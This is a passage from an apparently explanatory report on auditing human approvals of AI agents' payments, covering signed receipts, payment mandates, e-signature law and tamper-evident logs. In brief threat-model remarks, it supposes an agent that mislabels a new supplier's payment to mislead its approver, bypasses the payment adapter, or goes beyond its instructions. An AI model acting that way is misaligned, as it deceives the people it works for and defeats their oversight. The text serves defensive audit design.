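2. Recompute the hash of each authorization context. Confirm that each one contains the action hash and the policy hash, and that each names a different approver. The attempt number must match the one the payment system marked as used.
3. Check each signature against the approver's public key, and confirm that the key was valid when the system issued the request.
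4. Confirm that the agent isn't among the approvers, that nobody counts twice, and that there are enough approvals.
5. Check the Merkle proof and the log's own signature.
6. Confirm that the signing and the use both fall between the issue time and the expiry time.

If somebody changed the account number after Chen signed, the check fails at the first step. If they also recomputed the action hash, it fails at the second step, because the context still contains the old hash. If they replace the hash in the context too, it fails at the third step, because Chen's signature no longer matches the context. To pass the third step, they would need Chen's key or another key that the directory lists as Chen's.

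The fourth step doesn't prove that an action received as many approvals as the policy required, because it takes the required number from the authorization context, which the operator's software wrote. If the policy called for two approvers and the software wrote "1", a receipt with Chen's signature alone would pass. To find out how many approvals were required, the auditor has to check the policy's hash and then read the policy itself.

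The sixth step compares times that are all in the receipt, and their accuracy depends on the clocks of the systems that wrote them. Version 12 also acknowledges that somebody who steals Chen's key in September can sign an approval dated June, and the signature will look exactly like a genuine one from June. An auditor needs outside evidence to establish the real order of events, such as an independent timestamp or a copy of the log's state that someone had already accepted. Schrock says the result should be "indeterminate" if there is no such evidence.

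An offline check also can't show whether the company has since revoked Chen's key. That usually doesn't matter for an approval given months ago, because the key only had to be valid then. The receipt doesn't prove that the bank sent the money either. The payment system might have marked the approval as used just before its connection to the bank failed. The auditor still has to find the wire in the bank's records and compare the amount and the account.

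This software is new. Schrock's company has published three programs that verify receipts, each written in a different programming language. They give the same results on the published test cases, but all three come from the same code repository, so they could all contain the same mistake. A separately written program passed 164 test cases on 11 July 2026, and the company has since added more. The checks that run before payment have only one reference program and 27 test cases, all from the same repository.

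Schrock's company has also checked the design's logic with mathematical models. In one, a computer proof shows that an agent can't approve its own request and that each payment uses up a separate approval. When the company removed the one-time check from the model, the proof software found a way to use the same receipt twice. The model assumes that signatures are unbreakable and leaves out clocks, errors in adding up amounts, and collusion. It also can't show that a particular company has set the system up correctly.

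### Keeping the evidence Chen reviewed

A valid receipt identifies the wire Chen approved, but it may contain none of the documents Chen relied on. Guarded commits, the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues in which a separate adapter holds the bank credentials, also preserves those documents. The policy lists the evidence that the reviewer must see for each type of approval gate. For the wire, this might be the invoice, the signed contract and the result of a fraud check. The system stores a fixed copy, or snapshot, of this evidence with the reviewer's identity and credentials, the policy version and the times. It identifies each item by its hash, so if someone edits the invoice later, the new version won't match the recorded hash.

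The adapter checks four conditions before it sends the wire. One is that the approval covers the route the workflow took. A payment workflow might have one branch for new suppliers and another for existing ones, and an approval given on one branch doesn't count on the other. The system, not the agent, must supply the route, either by recording it directly or by reconstructing it from signed entries for each step.

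The other three conditions are the checks described earlier on the policy version, the wire's hash and any reused approval. The policy check also covers the state of the approval ledger, which the system fixes when the transaction begins. If Chen corrects the account number before approving, the record contains separate hashes of the original wire, the correction and the corrected wire, and the adapter will send only the corrected wire. The reuse check also applies when the system used an automatic rule instead of asking anyone.

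A guarded commit checks Chen's approval against the policy in force when the transaction began, so the approval would still be valid if the company adopted version 13 just after Chen signed. A payment system following Schrock's draft would refuse the approval in that case. An auditor who finds a wire approved under an outdated version therefore has to know how the company's system handles policy changes before treating the wire as a violation.

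Bindschaedler and colleagues tested whether they could reconstruct such records from 271,035 public traces, each the real review history of one item. Of these, 236,532 covered machine translations that people edited before publishing them on Wikipedia, 33,056 covered code changes proposed by AI agents, and 1,447 recorded people accepting, editing or rejecting a writing assistant's suggestions. In 252,386 of the traces, the data included the content the reviewer decided on. The replay reproduced the recorded hash every time.

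The perfect score shows only that the system can store content and reproduce it exactly. The replay didn't test whether the reviewers' screens had displayed that content correctly, or whether an agent could bypass the adapter. None of the traces contained proof of the reviewers' credentials, so the replay can't show that the design would catch an approval by someone without authority. The team also didn't compare the design with the approval systems that companies already use.

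The same data suggests that automatic approvals are risky, because they often differed from what people had decided. For translation, Bindschaedler and colleagues tried a rule that skipped human review for short passages from low-risk sources if they passed some basic checks. Human reviewers had decided differently in about 63% of the extra cases the rule let through. For writing suggestions, the system reused past decisions only when the context matched exactly. This skipped 72% of the reviews, and in about 38% of those the person had made a different choice.

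An auditor who counts approvals should separate fresh human decisions from reused and automatic ones. Guarded commits makes this possible because every reuse produces a new record that points back to the original decision, whereas an ordinary log might label all three kinds "approved".

The design doesn't require a signature from a key that only the reviewer holds. This is a weakness for outsiders, who have to trust that the adapter and ledger are honest. The snapshot would be more convincing if Chen's phone had signed its hash along with the wire.

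### Payment mandates for shopping agents

In consumer payments, more companies hold parts of the evidence. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open protocol for agents that buy things on a person's behalf. Google released version 0.2 when it donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that promotes passkeys. PYMNTS reported in April 2026 that a FIDO working group would develop specifications from AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent framework. Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, says AP2 standardises how people give consent and delegate to an agent, while Verifiable Intent standardises how that consent becomes evidence.

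AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides an approval into two signed documents. The checkout mandate covers what the person is buying and goes to the merchant, while the payment mandate covers the payment and goes to the companies that process it. Before anyone approves, the merchant signs the checkout, which lists the items and the price, and both mandates contain a hash of that checkout. If the merchant later claims that the agent agreed to a higher price, the checkout the merchant signed will show the original price.

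If the person is present, they approve the exact checkout, much as Chen approves the exact wire. Otherwise they approve constraints in advance. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of telling an agent to buy shoes when the price drops below $100. The agent later finds a suitable offer and signs the checkout with its own key. The merchant checks the purchase against the constraints and can require the person to return and confirm if it isn't sure the purchase meets them.

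Constraints of this kind may be enough for buying shoes, but they don't satisfy a policy that requires a person to approve each payment, because the person approved a range of possible purchases and the agent chose one. An auditor should check whose key signed the final checkout. If it was the agent's, the record contains no human approval of that particular purchase.

AP2 allows the key that signs for the person to belong to the company that provides the agent. A mandate signed with that key is similar to a Class C approval in Schrock's draft, since it shows that the provider vouches for the person's consent.

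AP2 provides better independent evidence. The merchant and the payment processor each return a signed receipt containing the hash of the mandate they acted on, and several companies may hold copies. In a dispute, an investigator can verify both mandates, recompute the hash of the checkout, and confirm that the receipts match. If the agent's provider altered its copy of a mandate, that copy would no longer match the merchant's. The specification leaves open how long each company must keep its copies, so the one an investigator needs may be gone by the time of the dispute.

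The specification's rule on repeated use is weaker than Schrock's. To prevent several purchases on one approval, a shopping agent must not present another set of constraints until it has received a rejection for the last one. But this rule relies on the agent to comply, and the specification treats the agent as a potential attacker. A cautious merchant or payment company would therefore keep its own record of used mandates.

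The mandates show what the user's key signed, not what the screen showed the user. AP2 therefore goes too far in saying that, after a successful check, investigators can use the mandates as evidence of "what the user, and each role saw". To protect the screen, the protocol requires that the software that displays the mandate and collects consent contain no language model. However, the company that provides the agent can also provide that software.

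### What was on the screen

When Chen signs, the part of the phone that holds the key receives a hash, which no person can read. Chen relies on an app or a web page to display the amount and the account. If it displays $24,000 to a familiar supplier but passes on the hash for the $240,000 wire, Chen's signature will still be genuine and the receipt will pass all six steps.

Thieves exploited this gap in February 2025, when they stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. Several authorised people had to sign before the funds could move. The attackers had tampered with the web interface the signers used, so it displayed a routine transfer while the transaction they were signing gave the attackers control of the wallet. The blockchain accepted their signatures because they were valid. It might have helped if at least one signer had checked the details on a system the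 attackers didn't control. Requiring more signatures would have added little protection while everyone was reading from the same interface.

For remote electronic payments, the European Commission's 2018 technical standards require banks and other payment firms to link the authentication code to a specific amount and payee. The payer must be able to see both, and the code stops working if either changes. A fraudster who intercepts a code for a €50 payment to a bookshop can't use it to send €5,000 to someone else.

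The rule covers only the amount and the payee, which is reasonable for a payment. But deleting files involves no payee. For actions like that, the approval would have to cover every detail that affects the outcome, and the screen would have to present those details in a form the approver can take in. For example, approvers wouldn't read a complete list of 4,000 file names.

Schrock requires the signing app to build its display from the exact data that it hashes, not from a separate description. Otherwise the agent could write "monthly supplier payment" and leave out that the supplier is new. For high-value payments, the policy hash must also cover the display template, so that nobody can drop the account number from the screen unnoticed. Above a threshold that the company sets, Chen must see the amount and the account a second time, through a channel that the operator's software doesn't control,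 such as a message sent directly from the payment system to Chen's phone.

These are rules for the software, and a receipt alone doesn't prove that anyone followed them. In July, Schrock wrote that any difference between what the screen displayed and what ran would be "detectable after the fact with proof rather than testimony". The current version drops this claim. The receipt contains the data Chen signed but not what the screen displayed, so if Chen insists that the screen showed $24,000, the receipt can't confirm or refute this. Schrock credits the correction to Arun Thallapelly, who wrote a related proposal and pointed out that the evidence has to include the displayed content.

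The draft now has an optional way to do that. The app hashes what it displays and puts the hash in the authorization context, so Chen's signature covers it. A separate file holds the displayed content. An auditor can hash the file, compare the result with the signed value, and then regenerate the display from the action object to check that it matches the file. If company policy requires display evidence, the payment system must reject any approval whose evidence is missing, doesn't match, or comes from a source the system doesn't already trust.

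The operator has to keep the file for as long as the receipt. If it keeps only the hash, the auditor can verify a copy found elsewhere but can't recreate a missing one. In Guarded commits, Bindschaedler and colleagues similarly say that the system should record which version of the display software it used, so that someone can later run the same version on the same snapshot. Neither design records what Chen learned in other ways, such as from an email from the supplier or a conversation with a colleague.

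A stored copy is also only as reliable as the software that made it. In an attack like the one on Bybit, a tampered interface could display a harmless transfer and save an accurate description of the malicious one. The copy would match the signed data, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the signers had seen what they signed. A second, independent display guards against this, especially if its sender keeps a record. If the bank had texted Chen the amount and the last digits of the account at 17:22, the auditor could ask the bank for the message.

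## When the law treats a click as a person's signature

The receipt for the $240,000 wire contains a digital signature, but the law defines an electronic signature more broadly, as any electronic mark or process that a person adopts in order to sign. A typed name or a click can qualify. Policies and regulations often require a "signed" approval without mentioning cryptography, so an auditor may have to decide whether the log line "approved by J. Chen, 17:24" is enough. In the United States it may well be, if the company can prove that Chen clicked.

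### Intent, association and attribution

Congress passed the Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce Act (ESIGN) in 2000. Every state except New York has enacted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a 1999 model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Under both, a signature cannot be denied legal effect solely because it is electronic.

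The two definitions are almost identical. ESIGN's definition in the US Code (govinfo, *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*) covers any electronic "sound, symbol, or process" that is attached to or logically associated with a record and that a person executes or adopts "with the intent to sign the record".

Intent separates a signature from other uses of the same technology. UETA's official comments accept a shopper's click on "I agree", a name in an email and even a voice on an answering machine, if the person meant to sign. They also note that someone may use a private key "solely as an access device with no intention to sign". So when Chen unlocks the approval app with a passkey in the morning, Chen hasn't legally signed anything, even though the phone has produced a digital signature.

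At 17:24 the screen shows the wire and a button marked "Approve", and pressing it probably shows an intent to sign. The button doesn't have to read "Sign". Orrick's *District Court* (2022) reports that a federal court in Washington held a man to an agreement with his former firm because he had pressed an "acknowledge button". A click on "Next" would be harder to defend as a signature, so an auditor should ask for a copy of the screen as well as the log.

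Unlike an ink signature, which is on the same page as the words it approves, a click has to be linked to a record, and neither statute specifies how. A request number next to Chen's name might be legally enough, even if an administrator could later edit the request it refers to. An action hash makes a much stronger link than the statutes require.

The remaining element is attribution, which means proof that the signature was the act of a particular person. Section 9 of UETA allows a company to prove this "in any manner", including by showing that a security procedure works. The comments give examples of procedures ranging from public-key cryptography to a phone call or a mother's maiden name. None of them creates a legal presumption, but a better procedure gives the judge or jury more reason to believe that Chen clicked.

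UETA applies only to records and signatures relating to a transaction between two or more people or organisations. Chen's approval of a payment to a supplier is an internal step, but the Act's comments include internal auditing and accounting records related to a transaction among the records it covers, so the approval probably falls within the Act.

### How courts decide who clicked

Most of the litigation concerns employees and consumers who deny signing an arbitration agreement, a promise to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. In 2014 a California appeals court considered a signature that looked much like the entry in Chen's log. Ernesto Ruiz, a service technician, had sued his employer, Moss Bros., over unpaid overtime. The company produced an agreement that, according to Cascino (2014), bore the words "Ernesto Zamora Ruiz (Electronic Signature)" and the time 11:47:27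 on 21 September 2011. Ruiz didn't recall signing it.

Moss Bros. lost because its witness declared that Ruiz had signed but did not explain how the company knew the signature was his, according to midpage's case summary, *Ruiz v. Moss Bros. Auto* (2014). The court wouldn't infer that it was his from the rule that all employees had to sign. A law firm's account on JD Supra notes that the witness never said that only someone using Ruiz's login ID and password could have placed the signature. The company may have had that evidence and failed to present it. Orrick (2016) reports that another California employer won that year with a declaration that did explain this and gave dates, times and IP addresses.

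The Texas Supreme Court went further in 2021, in *Aerotek, Inc. v. Boyd*. Four workers had sued Aerotek, a staffing company, for racial discrimination. They admitted completing its online hiring application but swore that they had never seen the arbitration agreement in it. Chief Justice Hecht set out the company's evidence. Each worker had created a user ID, a password and security questions that Aerotek didn't know. The software time-stamped nearly every action, and it wouldn't accept an application until the worker had signed every document. After that, Aerotek couldn't alter the forms.

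A program manager who had helped design the system demonstrated it in court. The appeals court had found her evidence insufficient, partly because she wasn't an IT expert and nobody from the software's developer had testified. The supreme court thought she knew the system well enough. It held that once a company has proved its security procedures, the signer must offer evidence of how else the signature could have got there. The workers had offered four almost identical denials and hadn't asked for forensic tests.

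Eight justices joined that ruling. The ninth, Justice Boyd, argued in *Aerotek, Inc. v. Boyd* that the court should have followed a 90-year-old case in which a woman's testimony that she had never signed a notarised deed was enough on its own for a jury to consider. Justice Boyd's position has some appeal when the company controls the software, because a worker who didn't sign may not know where the fault lies and can't easily pay an expert to look for it.

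Detailed records can also weaken the case of the company that produces them. In 2022 a lender emailed a 33-page loan package to the daughter of Harold West, a man in his nineties with dementia who didn't use email or a mobile phone. The records in the California Court of Appeal's *West v. Solar Mosaic LLC* (2024) show that someone opened the package at 6:29:30 p.m. and finished signing Harold's name, in seven places, at 6:29:43. The court thought it very unlikely that Harold had done this in 13 seconds. The timestamps came from DocuSign, a widely used signing service, and nobody suggested that they were wrong, so the lender's own records were evidence that someone else had signed.

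Courts disagree about how much a certificate from such a service proves. A New York appeals court, in a ruling published by FindLaw, accepted a signature certificate and an audit log as sufficient initial proof, without a statement from anyone with personal knowledge of the facts. In *Lopez v. Meraki Solar, LLC* (2025), a case in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, a couple denied signing a solar loan and, unlike Aerotek's workers, said the email addresses used weren't theirs. The judge held that their sworn denials were enough to put the DocuSign-certified signature in dispute, and ordered further investigation into who owned the addresses.

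To prove that the signature approving the wire was Chen's, a company would need a witness who could explain how Chen got the account or key, who else could have used it, and whether an administrator could reset it. A log that shows only a name and a time would leave the company without that evidence, as Moss Bros. was.

The people named in these disputed agreements had good reason to deny signing them, but an auditor may face a false approval that nobody involved wants to dispute. If Chen's assistant approved the wire with Chen's password, the company, the assistant and Chen may all prefer to say that Chen did it. Courts don't usually require proof of a signature that nobody contests, so the auditor has to question who gave the approval, as an opposing party would in court.

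### Signing for somebody else

An assistant's click can legally be the signature of the person the assistant acts for. The comments to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) include the example of an employee who, with authority, types another person's name on an emailed purchase order. The signature belongs to the person named, as it would on paper, because the ordinary law of agency allows one person to authorise another to act for them.

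A signature made on someone's behalf without their authority usually doesn't bind them. In the West case, the daughter had no authority to bind her father, and midpage's *West v. Solar Mosaic, LLC* (2024) records that his hesitant answers on a phone call with the lender didn't amount to accepting the loan afterwards. Evidence that someone habitually signed for others can also cast doubt on signatures that might be genuine. Seyfarth describes another California case in which an employee presented evidence that a human resources manager had completed other employees' paperwork without them. The employer failed to prove that the employee herself had signed.

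A person or company can also adopt an unauthorised signature later, which lawyers call ratification. A North Carolina appeals court applied this rule in 2018 to IO Moonwalkers, a hoverboard seller whose owner believed that a salesman for the card-payment provider had signed the contract in his name. According to the opinion on cite.case.law, it did not matter who had signed, because someone using the company's email account had viewed the contract before and after the signing, and the company had then used the service for months and followed the contract's terms.

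These rules work well for contracts, where the main concern is whether the other party can rely on the deal, but less well for required approvals. If company policy requires the controller's own judgement, a signature that Chen authorised the assistant to give is legally Chen's, even though Chen hasn't judged the payment. If Chen looks at the wire the next morning and says it was fine, that might ratify the payment, but Chen still didn't approve it before the money left.

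Whether Chen may delegate depends on the policy or law that requires the approval. Many companies let a deputy approve payments during an absence, but under California's medical-necessity law, an insurer's doctor couldn't pass the decision to an unlicensed assistant. Where delegation is allowed, the deputy should sign under their own name, with a separate record of who delegated the authority and for how long. An auditor can then check whether the deputy had authority that day, which is impossible if every approval carries Chen's name.

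### Contracts made by software

UETA's comments apply the same reasoning to machines. If a company's computer issues a purchase order in the company's name when stock runs low, the company has signed it. Both American statutes call such a program an "electronic agent", meaning software that someone uses to initiate an action or respond to one without review by an individual. The comments treat it as a tool and its user as generally responsible for the results. UETA's drafters foresaw that artificial intelligence might let software act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

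ESIGN's rule, in govinfo's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*, is more cautious. Nobody may refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, "so long as" the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. That condition leaves room to argue about an AI agent that goes well beyond its instructions. UETA's introduction states more bluntly that machines bind their users "regardless of whether human review of a particular transaction has occurred".

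If Chen's company lets its accounting agent order $240,000 of equipment, the supplier can probably hold the company to the order even if nobody there saw it, because the supplier relied on what the company's system sent. A rule that a person must approve such orders is meant to put a human decision between the agent's proposal and the action. The order can be a valid contract and still breach that rule, so proving that the contract is enforceable doesn't show an auditor that a person approved the order.

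The bank's acceptance of the wire is similarly good evidence that someone had the right credentials, but poor evidence that Chen approved it. UETA leaves wire transfers to Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, the states' shared body of commercial law. Under Article 4A, a company and its bank can agree on a security procedure for payment orders. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the company generally bears the loss from an order that passes, even if nobody at the company authorised it, unless the company can prove that the breach didn't come through its own people or systems.

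ESIGN removes requirements that a record be on paper or signed in ink, but it leaves other legal duties unchanged. An insurer could use it to let a doctor sign with a click instead of a pen, but the doctor would still have to consider the patient's history.

Recent proposals on AI agents have also focused on contracts. In 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can enact. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the Model Law attributes an automated system's actions to the person using it. The European Law Institute, a body of lawyers and academics, followed in 2025 with model rules for digital assistants that make contracts for consumers. Lawmakers who adopted both would give businesses more certainty about who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing, but they would still have to decide what proves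 that a human approved a purchase.

### Europe's three levels

American law puts a click and a cryptographic signature in the same category, and the parties to a dispute argue about the evidence afterwards. The European Union's eIDAS regulation, adopted in 2014 and amended in 2024, divides signatures into levels and gives the highest one a special legal effect.

The lowest level, usually called a simple electronic signature, is any electronic data that a person uses to sign and that is attached to or logically associated with other data. An advanced signature must also be uniquely linked to the signer, be able to identify them, and reveal any later change to the signed data. It must be made with a signing key that the signer can, with a high level of confidence, use under their "sole control". A qualified signature is an advanced one made with a certified device and backed by a qualified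 certificate. A provider supervised by a national authority issues the certificate after checking the signer's identity.

A court may not reject a simple or advanced signature as evidence merely because it is electronic or not qualified, but it can decide how much weight to give it. Only a qualified signature has the same legal effect as a handwritten one throughout the EU. National law may add to this, as in German civil courts, where a document with a valid qualified signature counts as genuine unless specific facts raise serious doubt that the key's holder made the statement. This is close to the result in Aerotek.

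Under EU law, a signer can have "sole control" of a key stored on a provider's server. The EU loosened an older wording to allow this, as long as the provider's security keeps everyone else from using the key. At the qualified level, the provider must also be qualified. An employer that keeps Chen's key on its own server would have trouble showing that Chen alone controls it.

A signature made with the key on Chen's phone probably counts as an advanced signature. Its weak point is identification, because only the company's own directory of approvers links the key to Chen. To be a qualified signature, it would also need the certified device and the certificate. A logged click is at most a simple signature.

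Under eIDAS, only a human can be a signatory. Companies and other organisations use electronic seals, which show where data came from and that nobody has changed it. An AI agent could apply its operator's seal to a payment request, and an auditor who found only a seal would know that the record contained no human's signature. In the United States, a company counts as a "person" who can sign, so an auditor there would have to find out whether a human was involved.

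### The US rule for drug and device records

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has regulated electronic approvals for longer and in more detail than almost any other authority. Its rule, 21 CFR Part 11, dates from 1997 and applies to records that FDA regulations require from makers of drugs, medical devices and other products. A typical example is a quality manager's approval of a batch of tablets for sale. The rule would apply in the same way if an AI agent had reviewed the test results and proposed the release.

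The signed record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. These details must appear whenever someone displays or prints the record. Stating the meaning shows whether a person clicked to confirm that they wrote a report, read it or authorised its use, which ESIGN and UETA leave ambiguous. An inspector can then see if a manager signed for "review" but nobody signed for "approval".

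The signature must also be linked to its record so that nobody can cut it out or copy it to another record "by ordinary means". The rule doesn't specify a method. A database that stops ordinary users from moving signatures can comply, although its administrator might still be able to move them. Hashing the batch record and signing the hash would protect the link against the administrator as well.

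Each signature belongs to one individual, and the company may never reassign it. The company must verify the person's identity before issuing the signature and certify to the FDA that its staff's electronic signatures are legally binding. A signature without biometrics needs at least two components, such as a user ID and a password. During one continuous session, the manager must use both for the first signature but may use only one for those that follow. The company must also run the system so that nobody else can use the manager's signature unless at least two people collaborate. Sharing a password is therefore a violation even if the manager agrees to it, and a deputy must sign with their own signature.

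Finally, the system must keep a time-stamped audit trail of every entry that creates, changes or deletes a record, and changes must not hide the earlier version. The company must keep the trail at least as long as the record, and FDA inspectors can copy it. Since 2003, however, FDA guidance has been lenient about Part 11's own requirements for audit trails, validation and record retention. That leniency doesn't cover the signature rules, and companies must still meet the record-keeping requirements in other FDA regulations.

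A company that the FDA doesn't regulate could copy most of this for its AI agents at modest cost. The table compares how well the two records of Chen's approval would meet each set of rules.

| Rules | Log line: "approved by J. Chen, 17:24" | Wire details signed with the key on Chen's phone |
|---|---|---|
| ESIGN and UETA | Can be a signature if Chen clicked with intent to sign and the entry is tied to this wire; the company has little proof of either | Can be a signature on the same terms, with much better proof |
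| eIDAS | Simple at best | Probably advanced; qualified only with a certified device and a qualified certificate |
| 21 CFR Part 11, if it applied | Shows a name, a time and a meaning, but lacks a date and any link to the exact record | Strong link to the record; the company would still need to display the meaning, check Chen's identity and keep an audit trail |

### Signed but unread

A valid signature under any of these rules shows little about whether the signer read the document. Contract law generally holds people to what they sign whether or not they read it, unless there was fraud or another recognised defence. Otherwise, anyone could escape a bad contract by saying they hadn't read it. In Aerotek, the system recorded one worker signing the arbitration agreement at 6:42 p.m. and submitting the whole application at 6:43. The court used such timestamps to decide who had signed, and didn't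 need to consider how carefully they had read the agreement.

Evidence that somebody opened a document doesn't prove much more. In the Moonwalkers case, the owner said he "may have glanced at" some of the emails. The company didn't dispute the records showing that someone had viewed the contracts, so the court treated the company as knowing their terms. That was fair to a payment provider that had sent the contract and received months of cooperation. An auditor who applied the same standard to Chen would count every opened request as an informed review.

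ESIGN's extra protection for consumers has a similar gap. Before a business replaces legally required paper disclosures with electronic ones, the consumer must consent in a way that reasonably demonstrates they can access the electronic format. A consumer can do this by opening a test file, which shows only that their computer can open the format.

Signing without reading becomes a more serious legal matter when the signer also vouches for having checked something, as bank employees did in the mortgage affidavits of the robo-signing scandal. Part 11's stated meanings can attach this kind of claim to an approval. If Chen signs under the words "I have compared the account number with the supplier's signed contract", an auditor can test that statement against the contract and the access logs. The statement may still be false, and Chen could get used to signing it without looking. But Chen would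 then have to defend a false statement rather than a careless click, and regulators that require meaningful human involvement would have a specific claim to ask about.

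## How records are protected from alteration and omission

A signature protects an approval from being edited, but it doesn't stop the company from deleting other records. If an approver refused a wire transfer at 17:10 and then approved it at 17:24, the company could delete the refusal, and every remaining signature would still be valid. An auditor can detect the deletion only if the records are linked to one another and someone outside the company has kept evidence of them.

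### Linking three records

In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. Here are three approvals from the company's log, with invented and shortened hashes:

| Entry | Content | Hash of previous entry | This entry's hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chen approves $130,000 to account …2208 | none | a41c… |
| 2 | Chen approves $240,000 to account …7731 | a41c… | 7be0… |
| 3 | Chen approves $118,000 to account …9014 | 7be0… | d935… |

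If an administrator changes the account number in entry 2, its hash becomes e206…, but entry 3 still contains 7be0…, so anyone who recomputes the hashes will find the mismatch. Deleting entry 2 breaks the chain at the same place. The administrator can repair the link by writing e206… into entry 3, but that changes the hash of entry 3, so in a longer log the administrator would have to update every later entry too.

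An auditor who wrote down the hash d935… that evening will therefore notice any change to the three entries. One short hash would also reveal changes to a chain of three million entries. If nobody outside the company has a copy of the hash, the administrator can edit an entry and recompute the whole chain without leaving a sign of the change. Deleting entry 3 is even easier because entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain, so the administrator doesn't have to recompute anything.

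### A tree over eight records

A chain is slow to check because an auditor needs every later entry, including many unrelated to the wire, to connect entry 2 to the latest hash. For this reason, *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026), a design for recording what agents do on their owner's computer, uses a Merkle tree instead. The tree hashes the records in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash, called the root, is left.

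```
                   root
               /          \
          h1234            h5678
         /     \          /     \
       h12     h34      h56     h78
      /  \    /  \     /  \    /  \
     h1  h2  h3  h4   h5  h6  h7  h8
```

Suppose the $240,000 wire is record 3. To prove that it is in the tree, the company gives the auditor the record and the hashes h4, h12 and h5678. The auditor hashes the record to get h3, combines that with h4 to get h34, adds h12 to get h1234, and adds h5678 to get the root. If the result matches the root the auditor already has, record 3 was in the tree. This is called an inclusion proof. *Merkle-Tree-Based Verifiable Public Data Auditing for Cloud Object Storage Using Smart Contracts* (2026) explains that a wrong hash leads to a wrong root, so the three hashes can come from someone the auditor doesn't trust.

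Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to the proof. For n records, the proof needs at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up. If the company's agents produce 90,210 approval records in a year, a proof needs at most 17 hashes, because 90,210 is between 2¹⁶ (65,536) and 2¹⁷ (131,072). With SHA-256, those hashes take up 544 bytes. *Building Trust in Autonomous Commerce* (2026) measured proofs of 10 hashes for 1,000 events and 16 for 50,000, which matches the formula. The larger batch took about 47 milliseconds per proof.

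The tree needs one precaution. A pair of hashes is itself just data, so somebody might present h12 and h34 joined together as if they were a record. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, prevent this by putting one marker byte in front of a record before hashing it and a different one in front of a pair. (Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs for the certificates that vouch for websites' identities. Much of the work on agent records borrows from it.)

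### Proving that a log has only grown

Every new record changes the root. Suppose the auditor noted the root on Monday, when the log held six records, and gets a new root on Tuesday, when the log holds eight. A consistency proof shows that Monday's six records are still there, unchanged and in the same order. Here it consists of h1234, h56 and h78. The first two combine to give Monday's root, and all three give Tuesday's. If the company had altered record 3 overnight, h1234 would have changed, and no set of hashes would lead to both roots. Laurie and colleagues show that such a proof needs at most one hash more than the log₂ rule gives, so at most 18 for 90,210 records.

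The check works only because the auditor kept Monday's root. If the company has the only copies of its old roots and the only key that signs them, it can delete an embarrassing refusal, rebuild the tree from the remaining records and sign the new root. An ordinary computer can do this for 90,210 records in seconds. The rebuilt log passes every test, including the signature test, because the company signed the new root with the right key. The company can't change the wire transfer details in an approval that Chen's phone signed, but it can delete the approval or move it within the log.

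Logs protected by a shared secret, described earlier, have the same weakness, and so do many record formats for agents. The Internet-Draft *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026) describes receipts that anyone can check offline, without contacting the issuer. But Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, notes that Acta's reference software signs on behalf of whoever runs it. An operator could therefore sign a false version with the same key, and it would pass the offline check.

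### Timestamps

A company can show that its records existed by a certain time by sending a hash of them to a timestamping service. The service adds the time, signs both and returns the result. It never receives the records themselves, and one timestamp on the root of a hash tree covers every record in the tree.

A timestamp proves that data existed by a certain time, but not when somebody created it. If the service stamped Chen's approval at 17:24:50 and the bank sent the money at 17:25:10, the approval came first, provided both clocks were right. If the company stamps only one root an hour to save effort, it can't prove that order, because a stamp from 18:00 is also consistent with an approval that Chen gave at 17:40, after the bank had sent the money.

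Timestamps also help prevent backdating with a stolen key, because a thief who signs a record in September can't get a June timestamp for it. Figuera applies the same idea to cancelled keys, relying on the time an outside log accepted a record because the signer can enter any time.

### Witnesses

A dishonest company could still keep two logs, showing the auditor one that includes Chen's refusal and the regulator one that omits it. It could get timestamps for both, and each log would have a valid root and valid proofs. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a log's operator can evade their checks by showing different people different versions, and say users must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party.

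Witnesses reduce the need to trust the company that keeps the log. A witness is a server, run by somebody else, that stores the latest root it signed for each log. When the company presents a new root, the witness requests a consistency proof and signs only if the proof shows that the new log contains the old one. The specification *tlog cosignature* defines the signature as a statement that the witness has verified this consistency. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* stresses that a witness does not check the contents of the log, so it would sign a log full of false approvals.

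A witness costs very little to run because it stores so little. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda added witnesses to a public directory of encryption keys, which delayed each update by less than a second. The directory requires signatures from two of three witnesses. Any two such pairs share at least one witness, so showing two versions of the log would require that witness to sign both.

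This protection depends on who controls the common witness. Valsorda's organisation, Geomys, runs both the directory and one of the three witnesses. It could get one outside witness to sign one version and the other to sign a different version, then add its own signature to both, without either outside witness doing anything wrong. That is acceptable in a demonstration, but for approval records, an auditor should count only witnesses that the operator doesn't control. Requiring both outside witnesses to sign would prevent this, but the log would stall whenever either was offline.

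Witness signatures include the time, which helps an auditor detect an outdated root. A log's operator could hide recent entries by handing out an old root, and Valsorda had to add a check for this after publication. For example, a company audited in January could present a root from November and hide every entry from December. The auditor should ask for a root that witnesses signed that week.

There are still few witnesses. Transparency.dev reported 15 purpose-built devices held by trusted custodians, but one Google team backs the whole network, so the devices are far less independent than 15 separately backed witnesses would be. The team also says on Transparency.dev that its development witnesses "should not be relied upon for any reason". A company can get much of the benefit more simply by emailing its root to its outside auditor every evening. The auditor then has a dated series of roots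 and can ask for a consistency proof between any two.

### A standard for transparency services

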